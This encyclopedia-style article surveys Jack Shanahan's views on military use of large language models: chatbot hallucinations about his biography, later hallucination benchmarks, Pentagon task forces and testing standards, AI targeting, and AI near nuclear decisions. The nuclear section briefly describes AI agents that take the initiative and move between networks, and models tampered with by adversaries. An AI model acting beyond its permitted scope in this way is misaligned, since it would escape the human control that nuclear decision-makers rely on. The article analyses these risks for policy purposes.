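# Jack Shanahan on large language models and frontier AI in military use

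## Shanahan's background and his first verdict on ChatGPT, to mid-2023

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who set up and led two Pentagon artificial intelligence organisations, Project Maven from 2017 and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from 2018 to 2020. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he has commented often on the military use of large language models (LLMs), systems trained to predict the next piece of text that can answer questions, summarise and write. He wants the armed forces to adopt them quickly for some work but considers them too unreliable for other work. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, he earned a chemistry degree and received his officer's commission at the University of Michigan in 1984, flew more than 2,800 hours as a navigator and weapons system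 officer, and later commanded intelligence units. He retired in 2020 after 36 years and has since become an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*.

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted software that would find objects in drone video from the campaign against ISIS. Google took a contract for the work that September. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest the next spring and a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue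 Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In November 2019, in remarks reported in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, Shanahan blamed a lack of openness about the project. He denied that Maven was "a weapons project", and thought it better that the dispute had come when it did than on the verge of a conflict. His denial referred to the software's function, which was to find objects, but Castelino noted that it could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. By May 2026 Google had a new Pentagon AI contract, and one of its researchers told Fortune (2026) that staff now found it harder to push back. Shanahan has since compared the Google dispute with Anthropic's.

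### From image classifiers to language models

Maven's software chose from a short list of answers. In 2017 the team's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Analysts, engineers and a data-labelling company prepared the images used to train the software. Testing such a classifier is simple in principle. Testers hold back some of the labelled images, run the software on them, and count how often it picks the right class, misses an object or raises a false alarm. The counts give a commander definite evidence of how well the software works, at least on footage that resembles the test images.

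Evaluators can't score a language model's output against a fixed list of answers. If an analyst requests a profile of a militant leader, two good profiles may have no sentences in common, and a bad one may be mostly right. To grade a profile, someone has to break it into separate claims and look up each one.

The model does use a fixed list at a lower level, its vocabulary. Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained the process to the journalist Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. (2023) for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT* (6 April 2023). For each new word, the model assigns a likelihood to every word in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier words partly at random, adds it, and repeats the process. The likelihoods reflect how words go together in the training text and don't measure whether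 the finished sentence is true.

To see how this yields plausible errors, suppose the text so far is "Shanahan graduated from ...". The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats each name as a single unit, although real models build names from smaller pieces.

| Continuation | Invented probability | True of Shanahan? |
|---|---|---|
| the Air Force Academy | 0.50 | No |
| the University of Michigan | 0.30 | Yes |
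| Ohio State University | 0.15 | No |
| Virginia Tech | 0.05 | No |

The Academy is the likeliest answer because many sentences about Air Force generals mention it. A model that samples from these odds gets the sentence wrong 70% of the time, and two separate runs give different universities about 64% of the time. A model that always takes the likeliest option gives the same false answer on every run, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is correct. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a biography contains ten facts and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the whole biography is correct only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

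The probabilities also depend on the text already in the prompt. Pasting Shanahan's official biography above the question might raise the probability of "the University of Michigan" from 0.30 to 0.98. Retrieval systems, which search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, rely on this effect.

### The test of April 2023

Breaking Defense asked chatbots about Shanahan and showed him the results. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified him as a retired Air Force officer, an AI expert and the former director of Maven and the JAIC. But its biography falsely described him as a graduate of the Air Force Academy, a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. "I've never had any association with DeepMind," Shanahan said. Almost every date was also wrong, some by nearly a decade.

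He called the output of the newer GPT-4 "almost as bad!" It contained different wrong jobs and dates, and two children who do not exist. When the journalists entered the same question again, each version of ChatGPT produced new errors. Google's Bard did somewhat better, though its answer still described him as a pilot and included assignments he never held.

Some of these mistakes are near misses. Many Air Force officers attend the Academy, and Shanahan did spend years in the F-4 and F-15E, as the officer who operated the weapons and sensors. According to the article, the models had blended what is typical of such officers with what is true of Shanahan. Michael Groen, the Marine lieutenant general who succeeded him at the JAIC, had a similar experience. Groen found ChatGPT 3.5's summary of his views on AI "pretty good", but the model got his birthplace, college and year of entry into service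 wrong. The DeepMind post and the two children fit better with Musser's account, in which a model that is asked a very specific question and has not memorised the answer "may just make something up".

The test's one real strength as evidence is that the subjects could check every line about themselves. It showed that three widely used systems got basic public facts wrong about men whose official biographies were online, and that upgrading from one version to the next did not fix the problem. No error rate can be calculated from it, because nobody counted both the correct and the false statements or repeated the question a set number of times. The chatbots also weren't given the relevant documents first, which is how an intelligence agency would more probably use them. Shanahan found it ironic that the system could have avoided these mistakes by drawing on his official Air Force biography.

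He also said more broadly, "The system does not know facts," and called it "a sophisticated word predictor". It is fair to call it a word predictor, but saying it knows no facts goes too far, because ChatGPT 3.5 got Maven and the JAIC right, and could only have done so from information it had absorbed in training. But it had no separate record to check a sentence against. Dimitry Fisher, a data scientist at the AI company Aicadium, told Breaking Defense that earlier language systems had separate mechanisms for memorising facts, but ran too slowly to be much use. The industry gave them up for the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which encodes only the probable relations between words.

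### Shanahan's verdict and Groen's

Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the model's sources. Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence" and said no analyst would use the systems except "with a hefty grain of salt". These errors matter in intelligence work because a profile consists largely of names, dates, units and places, the details that were wrong in his biography and Groen's, and its reader often has no easy way to check them.

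He did not want the Pentagon to wait for a fix, though. He used ChatGPT regularly and was "excited about the potential". He said back-office uses made the most sense in the near term, "from personnel management to budgeting to logistics". He did not explain in the published interview why these should come first. A likely reason is that a clerk can check a draft budget line against a ledger, and that a mistake there does less harm than a false report of an enemy's plans. In the longer term he saw "an imperative" to use the models across the whole intelligence cycle, from collection to the finished assessment.

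His more immediate complaint was that he did not see "a whole lot of action in the government" on using the models, although he welcomed a conference on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had announced. He preferred to give users the tools at once, limit what they could do with them, and concentrate on education, training and feedback. That August the Pentagon created Task Force Lima to study uses of generative AI.

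Groen agreed about experimenting but wanted the Pentagon to install narrow AI (systems built for one task) first, for jobs such as managing inventories, planning distribution and identifying threats. It could add generative AI on top when the technology was ready. "We don't want to be in the cutting edge here in generative AI," he said, and he thought practical use was still years away. He was the more enthusiastic of the two about generative AI's long-term use, because a system that takes questions in plain English lets people without technical training use AI and can connect subjects that specialised systems handle separately.

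Shanahan and Groen differed over what an organisation learns from a tool it cannot yet trust. Shanahan expected users to learn the tool's limits and developers to learn from users' complaints. Groen expected more from the data that the Pentagon would have to put in order to use narrow systems. The two approaches are compatible. Groen only hinted at one advantage of his, which is that a language model can retrieve the right document only if someone has stored it where the software can find it. Shanahan's approach makes sense because training a large workforce takes a long time, whatever the state of the models.

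Both plans assumed that hallucination might become manageable. Fisher thought a fix would take "probably a few years". Shanahan expected the big companies to spend heavily on the problem but left open how well their fixes would work.

### Hallucination in 2026

More than three years later, newer models and retrieval have greatly reduced the problem but not removed it. In the closest repeat of Shanahan's test, *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) asked some thirty models for his own biography and marked the errors by hand. GPT-3.5 made five errors and GPT-4 made seven. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made none, but Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine, so newer models were not always more accurate. The test covers one man and asks each model one question, and counting errors favours short answers. GPT-5-nano, which made no errors, also wrote the shortest biography.

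The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran a larger test, described in Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows that the prompt told each model to answer only if it knew. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions.

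On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered a record 67.2% of questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, half as many as GPT-5. The improvement came almost entirely from more correct answers, and Fable 5.1 still guessed wrongly nearly three times in four when it lacked the answer.

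Models do not have to guess, however. In October Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version with 3,000 questions that dropped those that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% on it, and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. If the test's net score is simply right answers minus wrong ones, Carbon, which scored 54, got roughly 59 right and 5 wrong in every 100, while Fable 5.1, which scored 46 with 68% accuracy, got 22 wrong. Carbon is safer for an intelligence analyst, even though it leaves more questions unanswered.

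These questions test recall. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations, shows the effect of looking things up more clearly. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, an automated judge fetched the cited source, read its full text, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. The table gives failure rates for two of the strongest models of the time, with and without web search.

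| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all four fields | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Wrong reference, research questions | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claim not supported by its source, research questions | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references. It was much less effective against claims that cite a real document for something it does not contain, which are harder to catch because confirming that the source exists does not reveal the error. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

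The figures overstate everyday error rates because Fan and colleagues chose hard and often obscure questions. The models also did worse on research papers partly because they could not open PDF files. The judge was imperfect too, matching human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Those annotators needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims, which suggests how long it would take to verify intelligence summaries by hand.

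When the document is in the prompt, the best models do much better. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) used 204 questions to test whether models would invent a figure that did not appear in the document supplied. Claude Fable 5 passed every time, GPT-5.5 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Shanahan's point about his Air Force biography therefore holds up well for a question that one reliable page can answer. An intelligence summary usually combines many reports, some of them conflicting, and none of these tests used such material. The *HalluHard* results are more relevant to that work, and they suggest that an analyst still has to open and read the cited reports. Automation bias (trusting a machine's output more than its reliability warrants) tends to erode that habit.

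## Task Force Lima and the case for fast adoption with testing, August 2023 to July 2025

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks founded Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, four months after Shanahan complained to Breaking Defense about the lack of government action on language models. In the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she told the task force to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor uses of generative AI across the Pentagon. She gave charge of it to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had absorbed Shanahan's old JAIC. Her five objectives were to speed up promising projects, bring scattered efforts together, assess what the technology would require in areas such as doctrine and training, teach people to use it responsibly, and coordinate with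 outside partners such as other agencies, universities and companies. The task force could write guidance and make recommendations, but other offices kept the power to set policy.

### How the task force sorted proposals

The task force's commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, described its work in March 2024 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, according to the transcript in *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Hicks had given the task force 18 months because otherwise, Lugo said, it would "start studying this problem forever". Within 30 days it issued interim guidance with two main rules. Existing policies, such as those on sensitive data, applied to the new tools, and a person remained accountable for anything written or decided with them.

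The task force also ran a portal where anyone in the department could propose a use. Proposals came from junior enlisted personnel and from Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. By March the team had about 230 proposals and was grouping them by the capability people wanted. Earlier, when it had just over 180, Lugo estimated that about 60% were only for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). Even simple uses had hidden risks, and Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarises a day's email but leaves out the one message ordering the reader to a meeting with the boss.

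By the end of 2024 the task force had reduced hundreds of tasks to 15 areas. Eight concern warfighting, including command and control, intelligence and cyber operations, and seven concern administration, including finance, health care and procurement, according to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. These categories are more useful for deciding which office should pay for a project than for deciding how much testing it needs. Logistics, for instance, is on both lists and covers a chatbot that drafts a supply request as well as one that recommends a route through a war zone.

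### What it concluded and what replaced it

The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) listed hallucination, the lack of explainability, security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as problems that restricted where the Pentagon could use generative AI. The CDAO advised leaders to deploy it only where it was well suited, but still wanted more pilot projects quickly, with testers embedded in them. It recommended buying commercial products and doing military research only where those fell short. It also found that even the most advanced pilots lacked computing power, and that purchasing rules written for hardware hindered continuous testing.

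The CDAO recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. In December 2024 the CDAO's new head, Radha Plumb, announced a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO would run with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* gives the planned spending as $100 million: $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, $40 million for contracts with small businesses, $20 million for computing and test environments, and $5 million for experiments with users. Plumb described the approach as "better brakes make faster trains" and said the reliability required would vary by use.

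Shanahan is not known to have written about Task Force Lima. In his December 2023 Senate testimony, he discussed the CDAO but not the task force. He and the task force favoured similar methods, including commercial products, early trials and training for users, but that is not evidence that he approved of how the task force applied them.

### The Senate testimony

In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December, Shanahan (2023) argued that the Pentagon was making progress on AI but still struggled to get beyond small projects. He wanted it to place "bigger AI bets" because funding matched neither its leaders' rhetoric nor the pace of private industry. He said that, with limited exceptions, it should buy commercial technology first and adapt it. He also wanted everyone, from new recruits to generals, to receive training throughout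 their service. He concluded from Maven that adding AI to an existing weapon or decision-support system as a "sidecar" has inherent limits, so he wanted the services to build AI into new systems early in their design.

Shanahan thought the Pentagon was so averse to risk that it was heading for irrelevance. He wanted to manage the risk by fielding "minimum viable products", basic versions that users can try while developers and testers work alongside them. He also called for AI assurance, his term for testing and evaluation, including adversarial testing, combined with the principles of responsible AI. He thought assurance should continue throughout a system's life and that, at this early stage, it might matter even more for AI than for other military equipment. He saw "no inherent contradiction" between assurance and moving fast.

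In the same testimony he warned that the United States and China might each rush untested and possibly unsafe AI into service out of fear of the other. He proposed talks between them to prevent a race to the bottom, though he also wrote that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

### Martell's standard

Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO when it launched the task force, was more cautious. On 11 August 2023, the day after Hicks signed her memorandum, he told the hacker conference DEF CON that the Pentagon needed "acceptability conditions" for each use of a language model, with measurements of how accurate the model was and how often it hallucinated. VentureBeat reported that for a soldier in the field asking how to set up new equipment, Martell wanted "five nines", or 99.999% correct answers, because a wrong instruction might cause an explosion. He added that people often ask a model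 about subjects they don't know well, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reported that he warned against using the models without effective ways to validate them and wanted reliable automatic checks on their output.

Martell thought the models were useful for some tasks, such as coding. But he wanted acceptance standards before deployment, whereas Shanahan expected much of the learning to come from users trying early versions. In March 2024 Martell told Congress that if an output was difficult to validate, he was "very uncomfortable with it", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024). That position fits Shanahan's preference for starting with back-office work. Martell also regretted not making more progress, in two years in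 the job, on measuring the value of models over time.

### Can testing keep up?

Whether Shanahan is right about speed and assurance depends on the use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, so no test can cover everything people will ask of it. Before ChatGPT was released, the CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) acknowledged that AI could not be tested under all operating conditions and proposed to keep monitoring systems after fielding them. Language models make the problem worse because they are trained to predict the next word but people use them for other purposes, as a defence testing expert explained in a discussion published by IDA, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon.

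Assurance can keep pace with adoption only if the use is narrow enough for testers to collect typical examples and they can grade the answers quickly. The results must also stay valid when the supplier updates the model, or testers must be able to retest it in time.

The number of test examples needed depends on the error rate the user can tolerate. If a model errs at a rate p, independently on each question, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below p therefore needs about 3/p correct answers in a row. The table also shows how long checking by hand would take at 12 claims an hour, the approximate pace of the human annotators in the *HalluHard* study.

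| Highest acceptable error rate | Correct answers needed in a row | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 (five nines) | 300,000 | 25,000 |

A small team can test a drafting or search tool to the first standard in a few days, but testing one to the last standard would take one person about 12 years. Even Claude Fable 5's perfect score on the 204 document questions in *HALC-Bench* only rules out an error rate above about 1.5%, and only for questions of that kind. Automatic grading is faster, but it has to be more accurate than the standard it certifies, and in *HalluHard* about 12% of the automatic judge's decisions differed from those of people. Code is easier to test because testers can run it and see whether it works.

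Five nines (99.999 percent) may be too strict a standard for many uses, because the people a model would replace also make mistakes, and the manuals it would replace contain errors. A fairer test compares staff who have the tool with staff who do not. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer told the CSIS audience that the Pentagon ran such a test in March 2024. Logistics staff had to recommend quickly how to move supplies, some with a generative AI tool that showed its sources and others without it. Strohmeyer gave no results, but the trial was part of a series of experiments held every 90 days, so this sort of testing can be fast.

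Shanahan's approach relies on monitoring a tool in use, which works only when somebody notices the errors. In Lugo's email example, the reader finds out about the missing message after missing the meeting. A false detail in an intelligence summary might never be noticed. Shanahan's claim therefore holds for narrow tasks with checkable answers and tolerable mistakes. It doesn't yet hold for the soldier's wiring question, unless the software can only repeat instructions that someone has verified.

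His word "inherent" allows for practical conflicts, and several have arisen. In a keynote on defence AI assurance, Johnson (2025) listed too few assurance staff and immature testing among the field's problems. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counted testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks to adoption. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive testing requirements not fixed by law, and ordered that frontier models be adopted within 30 days of release. Testing a single use by hand to five nines (99.999%) within those 30 days would take about 150 people working full time.

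*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that advocates of fast adoption are using an alleged arms race with China to discard safety thresholds that date from the start of the nuclear age. Shanahan did not propose lowering any threshold, and he warned about the same pressure. But the January 2026 strategy shows how easily an organisation can adopt his call for speed while weakening the testing he wanted with it.

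### Weapons and the five-year forecast

In his testimony, Shanahan did not rule out autonomous weapons. He wrote that AI should mainly help people make better-informed decisions, but that "where appropriate and feasible" AI systems might also take actions "based on human-defined conditions", potentially including the use of weapons. He did not specify the conditions or who would set them, and he was writing about AI in general, not language models in particular.

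In *AI Targeting, Used in U.S. Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*, Manson (2024) paraphrased Shanahan's February 2024 prediction that five years would pass before the US military was comfortable with AI recommending the best weapon or the order in which to attack targets. He explained that if the military used such a system in an automated mode and something went "horribly wrong", "people will not use it for a long time." Confidence would have to come from exercises and from improvements made alongside real operations. The forecast was reasonable at the time, because US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack and found that it "frequently fell short", according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

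Even someone who cares only about speed could accept his reason as an argument for testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper testing delays a system by six months and that a disaster would put it out of use for five years. Testing then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than ten percentage points.

Use came much sooner than he expected. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the Maven Smart System, a successor to Project Maven's software that by then included Anthropic's Claude, was proposing targets and munitions for the campaign against Iran. That doesn't quite refute his forecast, which was about when the military would be comfortable, since commanders may use a system before they fully trust it. The war hasn't clearly tested his reason either. A US missile hit an Iranian school on the first day and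 the military kept using Maven, but officials blamed human error and outdated intelligence, not the software.

### The 2025 essay on adoption

On 21 July 2025 Shanahan and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, applied the case for adoption to the whole country in *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, published by Just Security. They rejected comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, because AI has no finish line. They argued that the United States would not beat China simply because OpenAI's models outscored Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's or Kimi K2, and that countries that used AI throughout their economies and armed forces would gain larger and more lasting benefits.

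Their main national security argument was that if more Americans understood AI, including when not to use it, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would have more recruits to choose from and would need to train them less. They also hoped that an informed public would be harder to deceive with AI-generated propaganda, although they conceded that training people to spot it has had mixed results. One obstacle was public opinion. They wrote that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years, compared with as many as 83% of people in China. They suggested regular AI demonstrations in libraries, modelled on the events that introduced rural Americans to electricity in the 1930s.

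RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes a similar case for an "AI diffusion marathon". Lawfare summarised and rejected the rival view that the first country to build AI smarter than people will dominate the world, possibly for good. Shanahan and Frazier called AI a contest that a country must keep winning, but they did not explain why an early lead could not become permanent. If it could, model capability would matter far more than they allowed.

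Their argument is stronger for the military's everyday work, where a slightly better model is of little value to a unit that doesn't use it. But they cited no evidence from military units and did not discuss how to test the models that the trained people would use. An analyst who has learned in training that language models make things up still has to find which sentence in a 30-paragraph answer is false, and that takes the slow checking that worried Martell.

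## Language models and AI agents near nuclear decisions, 2025 and 2026

Shanahan was wary of AI in nuclear operations well before ChatGPT. In September 2019, when he ran the JAIC and was pressing for AI across the armed forces, he said he hesitated about using it in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense (2019). Six years later he explained why in Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports limits on weapons.

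Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, began with the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He found the agreement encouraging, though nonbinding. He thought a ban on automated launches was fairly easy to write but left the "more complex and less understood" problem that AI may "create false confidence in the information that is shaping leaders' situational awareness". A president could personally make the launch decision, as the agreement calls for, but base it on a mistaken understanding of events.

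In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, described an extreme case in which an automated chain runs from the satellites and radars to a confident recommendation for the leader. A human is technically still "in the loop", but the leader knows only what the software has supplied. The nuclear powers support human control in principle but have not agreed how to put it into practice or enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*.

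### NC2 and NC3

Shanahan separates two terms that people often merge. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of presidential authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions, and Lin's examples of possible AI uses fit four of them.

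| NC2 function | What it covers | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting which missile parts will soon fail |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Choosing a cruise missile's flight path |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Combining sensor data that might reveal an air attack |
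| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Suggesting courses of action to commanders |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | None suggested |

The distinction matters because faults in NC3 and NC2 do different damage. A faulty communications system may lose or delay an order, and engineers can test for that. A faulty assessment gives the president wrong information even though it arrives on time and intact.

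In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures, but he thought indirect use was "all but certain". He cited General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to people, as a model of a clear public commitment to human control. In the same testimony Cotton promised to use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which is in some tension with Shanahan's judgement about direct use. Faster nuclear decisions are among the things Shanahan fears most.

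Accounts from 2026 suggest that nuclear AI was advancing slowly. In a June interview with War on the Rocks, two analysts said it was "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other concerns, though work on it continued. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way without the safeguards to manage it.

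### Four routes to a nuclear decision

Shanahan described four connected ways in which AI could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch without having any authority to order one.

**Cascading errors and emergent behaviour.** A flawed model, or one that an adversary has tampered with, passes a mistake to the next system, which processes it as correct data. Small errors at the bottom of such a chain can have large effects at the top. Several models working together may also produce results that nobody programmed, which Shanahan calls emergent behaviour. False alarms of this sort predate AI. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a good training tape contains exactly the data a real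 attack would produce, and only someone able to check information beyond the sensor data could tell the difference.

AI in conventional surveillance, weapons and information networks also affects what nuclear planners know, and they may be unaware of it. Shanahan's example is Project Maven's image recognition. Such software could label a column of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers, and an analyst could repeat the label in a routine report read by a nuclear planner who has never heard of the software. Lin adds that if a country lets an AI attack the satellites that guide its enemy's conventional weapons, the enemy may well see a strategic threat to its satellites, especially if its nuclear forces also rely on them.

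Shanahan considered the risk from language models in ordinary analysis "more immediate and underestimated", because federal agencies were already trying out the tools. An official may ask a model a question unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the answer may end up, without attribution, in an assessment that concerns them. He also expected adversaries to use the models to write disinformation aimed at warning indicators or at a military's internal messages.

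**AI agents** are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Shanahan wrote that they "pose enormous risks to nuclear operations" because they can take the initiative and move between networks.

Shanahan presented these as risks to investigate and documented no case in which AI had distorted a nuclear assessment. He also conceded that some of the effects might differ little from those of earlier technology. AI mainly adds more places where errors can enter, and prose or labels that look finished from the start.

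### "Too brittle, skewed, and opaque"

Even the most advanced language models of 2025 were, in Shanahan's words, "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. He did not define these terms. A brittle model does well on familiar material but fails suddenly on unfamiliar material. Lin's account of machine learning helps explain the other two terms. A model trained on internet text is skewed because it takes on the biases of that text. It is opaque because it stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so an analyst cannot trace how it reached a conclusion.

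His most specific argument, made in an endnote, is that a model can learn from war games, simulations and decades of deterrence theory, but from very little real experience. States have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice, and have seriously considered using them in relatively few crises since. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the same point to Breaking Defense (2025). He said self-driving cars still crash on highways, where training data is abundant, and asked what the equivalent data set was for nuclear war.

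The scarcity of past cases is a strong objection to asking a model whether an adversary will escalate. It is a much weaker objection to asking one to translate an intercepted message or find every mention of a missile base in a thousand reports, because examples of translation and search are plentiful. Human experts also have only two wartime uses of nuclear weapons and a handful of crises to learn from. Shanahan's answer was that an expert and a machine working together would be "the only solution" for the foreseeable future. This objection should outlast his others, because newer models hallucinate less but still have few nuclear crises to learn from.

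### What he would require

Shanahan demands, at a minimum, that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options disclose it. He also wants governments to map the indirect influence of AI on nuclear decisions, ranking the possibilities from most likely to most dangerous, and to share the results with senior civilian and military leaders. Adversarial testing, part of what he calls AI assurance, should expose weak points and prepare people to intervene quickly. He would accept an outright ban where the combined effects look bad enough.

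The mapping would be a very large job. The US Air Force owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and 100 systems have 4,950 possible pairwise connections, not counting conventional sensors. Shanahan admitted that no model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis and that exercises are "crucial, yet insufficient". He therefore invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof that something is dangerous does not justify going ahead with it. This is close to the reverse of his 2023 advice to field basic versions early and learn from users. The difference is defensible because a budget office can recover from a bad first version, but recovery may not be possible after a nuclear error.

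He has no objection to AI in warhead design, weapon safety and security, or scientific discovery, where he expects "clear value with minimal risk". Lin's tests for a lower-risk use help explain why. A lower-risk use has low stakes, leaves time for human review, has clear standards of success, and can be isolated if it fails. Most laboratory work allows weeks for review. The stakes in warhead design are high, but an error in a calculation would have to get through extensive checks before it affected a weapon.

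### Why disclosure matters: a worked example

Shanahan gave no numerical case for disclosure. The figures here are invented.

An analyst gives an attack a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Two reports then arrive, each five times as likely to appear if the attack is real than if it is not. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by five for each one and gets 25 to 9, a probability of about 74%.

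If both writers relied on the same language-model summary and added nothing of their own, the analyst has only one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 5 to 9, or about 36%. With a third report based on the summary, an analyst who counted the reports as independent would estimate 93%, but the correct figure would still be 36%.

The reports may not reveal this, because they may come from different agencies and use different words. Intelligence officers call the problem circular reporting. It happens without AI, but a shared summarising tool makes it easier to produce and harder to notice. Shanahan's remedy therefore needs more detail than he gave it. A label stating that a writer used generative AI would not show the analyst that both writers used the same summary, so the disclosure has to identify the summary and the documents behind it. If the writers used separate summaries from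 the same model, their errors might still be related, and the right figure would then usually lie between 36% and 74%.

### Automation bias

Even full disclosure helps only if the reader acts on it, and automation bias, or overtrust, makes that less likely. It leads people either to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all present in a nuclear crisis, to make the bias worse.

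*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested the effect in a national-security setting, using a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge of AI trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

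That pattern complicates Shanahan's call to train the whole force in AI, since a short introductory course might move people from mild distrust to overtrust. However, the participants were members of the public doing a survey task, so the experiment can't show how a trained warning officer would behave with minutes to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers some hope that automation bias will become less likely as people learn more about AI and gain experience with it.

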